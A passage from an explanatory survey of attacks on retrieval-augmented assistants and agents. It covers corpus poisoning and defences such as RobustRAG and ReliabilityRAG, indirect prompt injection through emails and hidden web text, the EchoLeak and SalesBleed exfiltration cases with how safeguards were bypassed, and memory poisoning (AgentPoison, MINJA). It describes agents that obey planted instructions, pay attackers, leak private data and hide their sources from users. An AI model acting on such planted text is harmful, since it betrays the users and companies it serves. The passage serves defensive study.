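Nearly all of this protection comes from the second check. On Natural Questions, it alone reduced attack success to 4%, compared with 33% for clustering alone and 68% for the third check alone. Clustering worked about equally well with the retriever's own embeddings, although Munir and colleagues had expected the different embedding model to matter.

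An attacker who rewords the question instead of copying it gets past the second check. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.97 of the five reworded texts still reached the top 50. This attack succeeded on 45% of questions without a defence and 32% with the first two checks. Running the third check on every question lowered the attack's success rate to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

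The third check depends on what the model learned in training. Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after that training, and the model abstained on all of them. The check is therefore least useful for recent and private facts, where a false document may do the most damage. It also sometimes discards legitimate passages that don't match what the model learned. The ordinary attack on Natural Questions succeeded 9% of the time when all three checks were always run, compared with 3% when only the first two were.

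TRIS failed when the system retrieved only five passages, and between 85% and 93% of attacks succeeded. Munir and colleagues blame clustering, which is unreliable with so few items. But five planted texts can also fill all five places, leaving no legitimate passage for any filter to keep. A planted passage that imitated a real Wikipedia article and changed only the name in the answer also passed all three checks. Similar cases account for most of the remaining successful attacks on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two pages. The researchers have not tested TRIS against attackers who know its embedding model or thresholds.

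### Finding the documents behind a bad answer

An operator can also investigate after a user reports a wrong answer. RAGForensics uses a language model to identify which retrieved documents were written to produce that answer, and the operator can then delete them so they don't affect later users. When Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-tested RAGForensics in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, it detected 85% to 99% of attacks, depending on the model and benchmark. But someone has to doubt the answer first, and by then the first user may have acted on it, for example by calling a phone number the attacker planted.

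Chen and colleagues propose a method called TRACE that looks for the attacker's answer before the model replies. It measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin an answer:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x)‖

TRACE uses gradients to measure how much a small change in each token's embedding would change the probability of a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". It takes the five most influential tokens in each of the five retrieved passages and joins neighbouring ones into phrases. It keeps phrases that recur in several passages, then repeats the calculation with each of them in place of the fixed phrase. If influential tokens recur again, it raises an alarm.

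The recurring words often reveal the attacker's intended answer. They included part of it in about 90% of attacks on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and in over 70% on HotpotQA. The calculation took one to nine seconds. It requires access to the model's gradients, which users of a commercial online model don't normally have.

With settings that favoured detection, TRACE caught over 90% of attacks in nearly all tests. With more balanced settings, it caught 88% and wrongly flagged 13% of clean questions. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, there would be about 150 false alarms for every attack detected. TRACE detects when several documents push the model towards one answer, but honest sources can do this too, and false alarms were more common when they agreed. Chen and colleagues assembled 17 sets of clean results in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, and TRACE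 flagged 39% of the tests that used them.

### Answering from each document separately

Planted text can do more damage when the model reads all the passages together, because it can include instructions to ignore the others or claims that they are outdated. The RobustRAG defence in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by giving each passage to the model separately and then combining the answers. A planted passage can still corrupt the answer based on it, but not the answers based on other passages.

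Suppose the bank assistant from the previous section retrieves ten passages, three of them planted. The planted passages have pushed out the three lowest-ranked honest ones, leaving seven. Five of these give the bank's real number, one gives an old number, and one gives no number, so the model answers "I don't know" for that passage. The attacker can use the three planted passages to promote a new number or to support the old one.

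| Votes | Real number | Old number | Attacker's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest passages only | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker promotes a new number | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Attacker supports the old number | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The real number wins in both cases. In general, if v₁ and v₂ are the honest votes for the first and second most popular answers, an attacker with k′ planted passages cannot change the result when

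v₁ − v₂ > k′

Here 5 − 1 = 4, which is greater than 3. If one of the five useful passages had not included the number, the margin would be only 3, so the attacker could create a tie and the guarantee would no longer hold.

When the condition holds, the result is the same whatever the attacker writes and wherever the planted passages rank, even if the attacker knows the whole system. But the defender has to assume a maximum number of planted passages. Checking that the guaranteed answer is correct also requires knowing the legitimate passages and the right answer, so researchers calculate these guarantees on benchmarks, and a live assistant cannot show users that a particular answer is guaranteed.

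The guarantee lapses as planted passages fill the top k. In the best case, every remaining honest passage gives the same answer, so the margin is k − k′ and the condition becomes

k − k′ > k′, or k′ < k/2

In a vote among ten passages, four planted ones lose if the other six all support the right answer, but five can force a tie and six have a majority. Real searches usually provide less support for the right answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 19% to 31% of the Google search snippets retrieved for three question benchmarks contained the correct answer word for word. That is two or three passages in ten, so three planted passages could match or outnumber them.

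### From votes to written answers

Votes are easy to count for multiple-choice questions. With free text, "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords, each at most once per separate answer. It discards rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the remaining words, without the passages. If n of the separate answers are something other than "I don't know", a keyword must appear in at least

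μ = min(αn, β)

of them. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3, so a word needs to appear in two out of ten answers. This stops a word that comes only from a single planted passage, which was the case they mainly tested. Three planted passages could still get a false word through. Preventing this requires a threshold above three, which would also remove correct words that only two or three honest passages support.

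With the keyword method and the Mistral-7B model, RobustRAG answered 71% of RealtimeQA questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an undefended system. With one planted passage in ten, a correct answer was guaranteed for 38% of the questions. Under actual attacks, 72% of the answers were correct. The proof does not rule out a stronger attack that would change the answers to the 34% of questions that were answered correctly but not guaranteed. The guarantee fell to zero when the attacker controlled five of the ten passages.

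### The cost when few documents know the answer

If only one passage answers a question, a single planted passage can match its vote, so voting can't guarantee the right answer. The right answer can also lose without an attack. RobustRAG lowers its threshold, the number of passages that must support a word, when most passages produce "I don't know", which lets a lone correct answer through. But if ten passages are retrieved and the model guesses from the other nine, the threshold rises to two and RobustRAG may discard the correct word.

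Questions that need facts from two documents have a similar problem, because neither document is enough when the model reads it alone. Munir and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy on HotpotQA, but got conflicting results. In one test under attack, RobustRAG answered 5% of 100 questions correctly. In a later run with the same setting and 30 questions, it answered 53% correctly, and 67% with a lower threshold. The researchers could not explain the difference and had used a simplified version of the keyword step, so the 5% figure is not good evidence of how much accuracy the method usually loses.

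Developers can recover some accuracy by giving the model passages in small groups. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, groups of three removed a seven-point loss in accuracy. However, ten passages make only four such groups, so three planted passages in different groups would corrupt three of the four answers.

### Why copies defeat a vote

Voting by document count gives an attacker a reason to publish more documents. The bank assistant resists three planted passages, but seven forum replies with the same false number could outvote the honest pages. Removing exact duplicates would not help much, because the attacker can use a language model to word each reply differently.

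ReliabilityRAG also looks for agreement, but it keeps whole passages, which preserves more information than keywords. The model first answers from each passage separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software finds the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict one another. The main model writes the final answer from all the passages in this set. In the phone-number example, the five passages with the real number form the largest set, since at most four passages can give the old number. When two sets are equally large, the software prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.

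The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of which contained a prompt injection. The biography scores are another model's ratings of quality out of 100.

| Defence | Natural Questions, no attack | Attack ranked first | Attack ranked tenth | Biographies, no attack | Attack ranked first | Attack ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
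| RobustRAG with keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The biographies show how much information the keyword method loses. ReliabilityRAG avoids most of this loss, but in this version rank only breaks ties, so a large enough group of planted copies still wins. Shen and colleagues simulated a contradiction checker that makes mistakes and found that the method tolerated about three malicious passages out of ten. If the checker were perfect and the honest passages were all relevant and consistent with each other, the method would tolerate any number below half.

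Another version gives passages different weights. It repeatedly draws small samples from 50 retrieved passages, answers from each sample and then selects a consistent set of answers. Higher-ranked passages are more likely to enter a sample. In the experiments, the weight of the passage at rank i was proportional to 0.9ⁱ⁻¹, and each sample had two draws. If planted passages hold a total share η of the weight, a sample contains none of them with probability

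P(clean) = (1 − η)²

This is how the formula works out for an attacker with five passages out of 50:

| Weighting and position of planted passages | Share of weight | Clean samples |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, any position | 10% | 81% |
| Weight falls with rank, positions 46 to 50 | 0.4% | 99% |
| Weight falls with rank, positions 1 to 5 | 41% | 35% |

For more than half of the samples to be clean, η must be below about 29%. An attacker could hold all of the bottom 38 places without reaching that limit, but holding the top four would exceed it. Publishing many low-ranked copies therefore achieves little, while reaching the top helps an attacker more than it would in an equal vote. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a single malicious document got into the final selection for 0.8% of questions when it was at position 50 and for 61.4% when it was at position 1.

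### Where the weights come from

Shen and colleagues suggest several sources for the weights, including PageRank (which scores pages by the links to them), citation counts and learned reliability scores. They used search rank because Google's results had no explicit reliability score. They argue that search companies have spent over two decades fighting manipulation, so an attacker will find it much harder to reach first place than fiftieth.

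Xiang and colleagues reject this assumption and treat rank as something an attacker can manipulate. The right view depends on the retriever. Unlike web search engines, many company systems rank only by similarity to the question, and PoisonedRAG's texts rank high in such systems. In Munir and colleagues' undefended test on Natural Questions, a planted text ranked first for every question. Weighting by rank in that case would give the attacker's text the most influence.

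The ReliabilityRAG experiments do not resolve this disagreement. The researchers reordered Google's results with a relevance model, because many snippets were incomplete. They then inserted the malicious passage at a chosen rank, so the experiments show how the defence behaves at each rank but not how hard it is for an attacker to reach that rank.

Giving a whole website one score is a problem when the site publishes text by strangers. A bank's domain may deserve a high weight, but a customer's reply on its forum deserves less than its contact page. If the indexing software records only the web address, both passages get the same score. The software would need to separate comments from the main text, as Graf and colleagues suggest for training data, and record each author. A digital signature could help confirm where a page came from, but a signed page can still contain a stranger's false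 comment.

### What models find convincing

When a system doesn't explicitly weight its sources, its answer depends on which passages most influence the model. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested this with contested questions and real web pages that supported opposite answers. It found that models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question, while features people often use to judge credibility, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect. This favours attackers, who can make a page seem more relevant by repeating the question in it.

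Asking the model to be more careful may not be enough. Shen and colleagues tested AstuteRAG, which has the model compare the documents with its own knowledge and choose the most reliable answer, and InstructRAG, which has it explain which documents are useful. With one false document ranked first among ten, GPT-4o-mini answered 45% of RealtimeQA questions correctly with no defence, 39% with AstuteRAG, 37% with InstructRAG and 70% with ReliabilityRAG.

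Newer models respond to the name of a source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave open-weight models conflicting statements attributed to different sources. The models generally preferred statements from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but repeating the statement from the less credible source could reverse that preference. Copies can therefore influence a model even when the system does not count votes. Wording also still influences models, as Korn's tests of CorruptRAG on GPT-5-mini showed.

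### The Pravda network

The Pravda network of pro-Russian news sites is the best-known real case where these problems may have affected public chatbots. The sites republish material in many languages but attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that the operators publish it for search engines and AI systems.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data, published an audit of ten chatbots. The prompts were neutral questions, leading questions and requests to write misinformation, all based on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their responses, and 56 of the 450 responses linked to articles from the network. The links suggest that at least some chatbots retrieved the material while answering. When a chatbot repeated a claim without a link, it could have retrieved the claim or learned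 it in training, and the source could have been the network or another site.

Alyukov and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, sometimes with a warning. They attribute these references mainly to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information. For example, a Pravda article may be one of the few pages that match a question about an obscure claim involving a small town.

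The two rates are not directly comparable. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote and included prompts designed to elicit them, so its figure is a poor measure of how often ordinary users see this material. Alyukov and colleagues' lower rates make it unlikely that the network has broadly changed what chatbots say. But a data void, where reputable outlets ignore a subject, does not rule out deliberate manipulation. Someone who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to publish on such subjects, because there is less competition for the top results.

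Voting cannot correct an answer if all the retrieved pages repeat the same false claim. Weighting pages by reliability may not help either. ReliabilityRAG scales the weights to add up to one, so if every page comes from an untrustworthy site, those pages still share all of the weight. The system would also need a minimum standard for sources, and would have to tell the user that it found no reliable answer if no page met that standard.

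## How instructions hidden in content take over an agent

A planted document can make a RAG system give its user a wrong answer. If the system can also send messages, open web addresses or pay bills, an attacker can plant an instruction and have the system carry it out. Early researchers on prompt injection assumed the attacker was the person typing into the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks by someone who never uses the system, and named them indirect prompt injection.

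### From planted text to tool call

The office assistant from the first section reads suppliers' emails and can pay their invoices. An attack on it has five steps:

1. The attacker emails the company an invoice and adds a line requesting a second payment to another account.
2. A clerk asks the assistant to go through the inbox and pay whatever is due. The model makes a tool call to open the messages, and the software copies the invoice, including the added line, into the context window.
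3. The model treats the added line as part of the clerk's request.
4. The model calls the payment tool with the attacker's account number. The software runs the call because the assistant has permission to make payments.
5. The money leaves the company's account, and the assistant reports that it has paid the invoices.

The model made an error only in the third step. The clerk's request was sensible, and both tools worked as intended. UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* give a similar example, in which a user asks for a summary of new mail and one message contains hidden instructions for the agent to delete files.

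The chance of harm is the product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(fetched) × P(followed | fetched) × P(call succeeds | followed)

The first probability is close to 1 for an attacker who emails an invoice to a company whose assistant opens every invoice. It may be tiny for an attacker who puts text on an obscure web page. The attack fails if any of the three probabilities is zero, so a developer can still stop it by blocking the harmful call after the model has followed the instruction.

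Greshake and colleagues built their own assistants on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for searching the web, handling email and saving notes. The tools returned prepared content and could not affect real systems. In one demonstration, an email made the assistant read the user's address book and forward the email to those contacts, whose assistants it could then take over too. In another, the planted text only made the assistant fetch further instructions from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change them later.

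The researchers also tested Bing Chat, a live Microsoft product that could read the web page a user had open. They put an instruction in a local page telling it to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but left the model to come up with the conversation itself. One of the researchers, posing as a journalist, asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about the researcher's plans and work, and then asked whether they wrote under a pen name. It later offered a link with the name attached.

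Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed the same prompts when they came from a web page. These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked. An attack on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot was much less effective when the researchers placed the attack text inside a larger program.

### Sources and sinks

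Security engineers can look for such attacks before they happen by listing every source and sink, then checking whether text from any source can influence any sink. The table shows this analysis for the office assistant, plus two capabilities that many assistants have.

| Capability | Source of outside text? | Harm if an attacker influences it |
|---|---|---|
| Open emails and attachments | Yes, anyone can send one | None directly |
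| Look up a supplier's record | Only if suppliers can edit it | None directly, but it puts private data in the context |
| Pay an invoice | No | Money goes to the wrong account |
| Open a web address | Yes, the page's owner writes the text | The address can carry private data to the page's owner |
| Show images in an answer | No | The clerk's browser can send out private data when it loads an image |

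Opening a web address is both a source and a sink, because it brings in outside content and sends data out. To fetch a page, the software sends the page's address to the host server, whose owner can log the request. If the model adds a customer's name to the end of the address, the owner receives the name. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can use tools that seem only to read information, including web search, to send it out.

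Sinks also differ in whether the damage can be reversed. UT Austin's slides note that a backup can restore a deleted file, but a password can't be made secret again once a stranger has it. They recommend the closest scrutiny for actions that reach the outside world and cannot be undone.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal private data from any agent with three capabilities. The agent can read the private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside world.

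An attacker can use planted instructions to steal data only if the agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data, and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. If the agent never reads strangers' text, an outsider can't plant an instruction. If it has no access to private data, it has nothing secret to send. If it can't send data out, planted text can still distort its answers, but the attacker never receives the data.

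Each capability may look harmless when a user adds it. Willison worries that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to language models, encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, none of whom can control the combination. A single tool can also combine these capabilities. GitHub's official MCP tool could read public bug reports that anyone can file, access private code and publish proposed changes.

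An agent's task often requires one of the three. For example, an agent that reviews a stranger's code has to read untrusted text, so UT Austin's slides suggest cutting off its access to secrets or the network instead. A later section covers such limits.

The trifecta covers only data theft. The fraudulent payment in the invoice example needs no private data, because the attacker supplies the account number and the assistant already has permission to pay. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files needs no outward channel. A designer who checks only for the trifecta would miss both attacks, but would find them by analyzing sources and sinks.

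### Text that people cannot see

A web page or HTML email contains text and code that controls how it is displayed. That code can hide some of the text from a person using a browser or mail program. Software that prepares the page or email for a language model often extracts the text with a parser, which may not leave out the hidden parts, so the model can receive words that the person would not see.

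A web page's styling can hide text by giving it the same colour as the background, making it too small to read or telling the browser not to display it. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* links to a demonstration by the company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The researchers put instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that looked like a technical guide. The agent followed the instructions, collected passwords and code from the user's project, and sent them out by opening a malicious website.

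Other text is invisible because of where it sits in the file. Programmers leave comments in HTML that browsers don't display, and Greshake and colleagues used one in their Bing Chat test. Documents also have metadata, such as title and author fields, which most readers never open. Web pages can include image descriptions for blind people whose software reads pages aloud, and sighted visitors usually don't see them. A model that can interpret pictures may also pick up instructions from the image itself.

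Barracuda, the security company whose invoice example Mascellino reported, also found attackers using zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and Base64, an encoding that turns text into unreadable letters and digits. The company recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters before the content reaches a model. This could also remove useful text, such as image descriptions, and would leave visible instructions in place. People often ask for a summary because they do not want to read the original, so they may miss visible instructions too.

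Barracuda analysed a campaign of emails that targeted both the recipient and their AI assistant. Each email had a password-protected attachment that led to malware or the theft of login details. Hidden text in the email could make the assistant's summary present it as legitimate or urgent. That summary could persuade the recipient to open the attachment, so the attack did not require the assistant to have a dangerous tool. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

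### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this information by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the attack works.

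The attacker needed no account at the company, and the employee did not have to open the email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot's search copied part of the email into the context window. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on several common workplace topics and repeated the instruction in each, so that different sections could match different questions. A planted document meets the retrieval condition in an attack on a RAG system in much the same way.

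The instruction was to find the most sensitive information in the context and include it in a web address in the answer. That information could come from earlier messages in the conversation or from internal files that Copilot had retrieved. The researchers got past all four Microsoft safeguards that could have blocked or exposed the attack.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block content with instructions aimed at the AI | The researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
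| Link filter | Remove outside links and images from answers | It did not recognise a less common way of writing them |
| Content security policy | Let the browser load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch any address on request |
| Source references | Show the user which documents Copilot used | The email included a request not to mention it, and Copilot complied |

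The researchers built the attack in stages. After they got past the link filter, the data could leave only if the employee clicked a link. They replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically, but the content security policy blocked it. They first got around the policy through Microsoft's SharePoint service, but this required the employee to accept an invitation. They then used Teams, which required no invitation and made the attack "zero-click". The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email.

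Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The email's sender, who was outside the company, had no permission to read the internal files, but Copilot did, so this is an example of the confused deputy problem from the first section. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

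Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the attack in June, and customers did not have to do anything. Neither company knew of any real victims. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit, where "real-world" means that it worked on a deployed product. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already demonstrated on a dozen products. According to Ravia, earlier attacks required the user to direct the chatbot to the malicious content, or severely restricted which data the attacker could take.

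Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes the less common links and embedded images from outside content. This makes it harder for data to leave, but the model can still read a stranger's email alongside internal files. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside content and keeping it apart from the user's question and documents. Willison writes that companies have usually fixed this kind of flaw by blocking the route the data took.

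Researchers have since found other ways to get data out of Copilot. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes an attack that began when the user clicked a malicious link. It sent data through Bing's image search, another approved Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, then announced three more zero-click attacks, found by Aim Security's former research group, now part of Cato Networks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the three routes as an image address, a link in a saved file and code that Copilot ran. According to Microsoft's documentation, the environment where Copilot ran code blocked outgoing traffic, but it did not block the attack that used code. Microsoft fixed all three flaws between 17 September and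 15 November 2026, and Cato knew of no real attacks that had used them.

### SalesBleed

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and its Agentforce product provides agents that work with those records. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) covers SalesBleed, an attack that the security company Zenity published in September 2026. The attacker put instructions in a public web form for sales enquiries. Salesforce saved the enquiry as a customer record, and an agent followed the instructions when it later processed that record.

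| | EchoLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Email to an employee | Public sales enquiry form |
| What triggers it | An employee asks Copilot a question | An agent processes the new record |
| Data at risk | Anything in Copilot's context | Any record the agent can look up |
| Route out | Image address, through Microsoft Teams | Domain name lookup |
| Reported to the company | January 2025 | June 2026 |
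| Fixed | May 2025 | 18 August 2026 |

Salesforce's software removes untrusted web addresses from an agent's output, but the attackers could get around this by using the domain name system (DNS). Before contacting a website, a computer looks up the site's name, and this request can reach a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore receive data included in the name, even if the page never loads.

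Text submitted through the form can be harder to recognize as external than an email from an unknown sender. Once in the customer database, it sits among records that employees wrote, and an agent may have no indication that a stranger supplied it. The SalesBleed instructions could also make the agent search for more data. Zenity's demonstration took company names and deal sizes, but the same search tool could usually also reach accounts and contacts.

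An earlier flaw in Agentforce, ForcedLeak, allowed the same type of attack as SalesBleed. In The Hacker News (2025), the head of Aim Security's research group called ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security showed attackers could also use public forms to steal data through both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce fixed SalesBleed by closing the gap in how it removes web addresses, but the fix does not stop an agent from reading instructions in a customer record.

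The victim of such an attack may not detect the data leaving. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in which hidden text in an email made the agent send information from the user's inbox to an attacker's web address. The agent sent it from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring software on the user's computer or company network could miss it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

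### Prompt injection as social engineering

Attackers once needed little more than a direct command. OpenAI gives the example of someone editing a Wikipedia article to include instructions for any AI agent that visits it. Models that had not been trained on such text often followed them. In March 2026, OpenAI claimed that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access.

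Its example is the restructuring email from the first section. The email mentions a meeting the recipient supposedly attended the previous Thursday and lists ordinary tasks, such as finishing job descriptions and checking budgets with finance. One task is to find an employee's name and address. The assistant is supposedly authorised to submit these details for checking, but they would go to a destination the attacker chose.

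The 50% success rate comes from tests that all used the same request, which told ChatGPT to read every source that might be relevant. The broad request probably helped the attacker, because the email was on the right subject and following its instructions could look like thorough research. OpenAI does not give the number of tests or the success rate for narrower requests, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the email would work against ordinary users.

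OpenAI bases its broader claim on its own experience and does not publish counts of each type of attack. EchoLeak gives the claim some support, since its email also looked like a business request to a person. Barracuda's examples include cruder commands and hidden text, so attackers still use the older methods. OpenAI also reports that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

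Social engineering makes it harder to separate a command from a false statement. Suppose an attacker wants the office assistant to send out a list of suppliers. The attacker could write an email ordering it to send the list to a certain address, or one claiming that the finance department has approved sharing the list with a new auditor at that address. The second email contains no order, so a model that ignores commands in emails but accepts their factual claims could treat the approval as real and send the list as part of its job.

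A stricter rule would let the assistant use outside content as information for the task but never as permission. The assistant could take a payment date from a supplier's email, but could not treat the email as authorisation to share the supplier list. This rule would also prevent the false authorisation in OpenAI's example from working, if the model applied it reliably.

Such a rule is difficult to apply because users often want an assistant to act on requests in outside content. An invoice is a request for payment, and a clerk may tell the assistant to handle whatever a supplier asks for. The assistant has to judge how much authority the clerk meant to give the supplier. OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers falsely claim that a refund never arrived, so the employer limits how much the worker can pay out instead of relying on the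 worker to detect every lie.

Even an assistant that checks facts may be unable to tell whether an action is authorised. In OpenAI's example, it could look for the Thursday meeting in the user's calendar, but finding it would not prove that anyone had authorised the assistant to send out an employee's address.

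## Poisoned memory, tool descriptions and messages between agents

Hostile text can persist after a session ends if the assistant saves it to memory, the notes it keeps about its users and past tasks.

### The memory cycle

An assistant with memory writes a note, stores it, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes this cycle with two equations. If τₜ is the full record of session t, including tool results, the memory after that session is

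Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where U is whatever process updates the memory. Before session t, the software retrieves

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the user's request and ρ is the retrieval method. In this model, text that an attacker plants in session 3 cannot act through memory until session 4, but it may do so in any session after that.

Suppose the office assistant reads an email in March claiming that a supplier has changed banks. The clerk has asked only for a summary, so the assistant pays nothing, but it saves the new account number. In May, the clerk asks it to pay a genuine invoice from that supplier, and it uses the saved number. A monitor that reviews each session separately would find a routine note and no payment in March, then a payment to an account in the assistant's own records in May. Neither session would look suspicious unless the software had recorded where the note came from.

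Products write and retrieve memories in different ways. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's model saves memories itself through a tool call, while in Mem0, a separate memory system, another program reads the conversation and decides what to keep. ChatGPT puts all saved memories into the context window, and Mem0 selects those most similar to the request. OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs continuously, keeps its memory in text files and loads some of them in every session. If an attacker gets a note into a file that is always loaded, the note enters the context whatever the user asks.

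### AgentPoison and MINJA

Some agents save completed tasks and retrieve similar ones as worked examples for new requests. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted false examples among these saved tasks. Each example paired a request containing a trigger phrase with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent.

Like the trigger words in attacks on RAG systems, this phrase works through retrieval. Chen and colleagues searched for one that minimises

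−(average distance from triggered requests to clusters of ordinary requests) + λ × (average distance from triggered requests to their own centre)

where the distances are between embeddings and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves requests with the trigger away from all others, and the second packs them close together. The planted examples are then the nearest neighbours of any request with the trigger, and ordinary requests rarely retrieve them. The search also favoured phrases that read naturally and led the model to the harmful action.

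| Agent | Records in store | Planted records | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Health records | 700 | 2 | 0.29% |

On average, the agents retrieved only planted examples for 81.2% of requests with the trigger, and 62.6% of requests ended in the harmful outcome. The success rate of over 80% in the paper's abstract therefore matches the retrieval stage, not the whole attack. Even 62.6% may be too high. In one test with Llama 3, the health-record agent chose the attacker's action in only 7.7% of cases with successful retrieval, but Chen and colleagues counted a harmful outcome for 68.9% of requests. Most of those outcomes probably came from other errors, since the model was right only a third of the time without an attack.

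AgentPoison's attacker needs write access to the store and a way to get the trigger into someone else's request. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack that needs neither. MINJA's attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all users.

In a medical example, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should use patient B's record. The agent repeats this reasoning in its answer and saves the exchange in its memory. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation. The agent keeps supplying the missing reasoning because it retrieves its earlier answers as examples. Eventually the memory contains ordinary-looking questions about patient A with answers taken from patient B's record. When another user asks about patient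 A, the agent retrieves these exchanges and makes the same substitution.

| Task | Model | Attack success (share of later queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Health records, one patient swapped for another | GPT-4 | 57.0% |
| Health records, one drug swapped for another | GPT-4 | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, one product swapped for another | GPT-4 | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, one product swapped for another | GPT-4o | 98.9% |
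| Exam questions, answer changed | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 68.9% each |

Across all the tests, 98.2% of the attacker's queries planted a malicious record, and attacks succeeded 76.8% of the time on average. But the memories started empty or with four records, and the researchers mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with only 30 or 50 ordinary ones. When they raised the ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% in the patient test but stayed above 80% in the drug and product tests. A January 2026 study of health-record agents, cited in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, describes MINJA's conditions as idealised.

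Screening the queries worked poorly. GPT-4o, told to flag anything potentially risky, caught 123 of 135 attack queries in the patient test but also flagged 34 of 50 ordinary ones. Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account. Where users share a memory, simpler attacks can also work. A Princeton University paper describes an attack on cryptocurrency agents in which one user plants a fake system message that interferes with another user's later request. In tests with over 500 attack cases, basic defences stopped most simple prompt injections, but even the strongest models followed poisoned memories more than half the time.

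### One email to a personal agent

A personal agent usually keeps its memory for one user, so an outsider has to reach it through something the agent reads. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single email could do this in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They set up real mail servers, put one malicious email among harmless ones and had agents process the inbox. The attack, MemGhost, uses a language model trained against a local imitation of a personal agent to write such emails. The attacker gets no feedback from the victim's agent.

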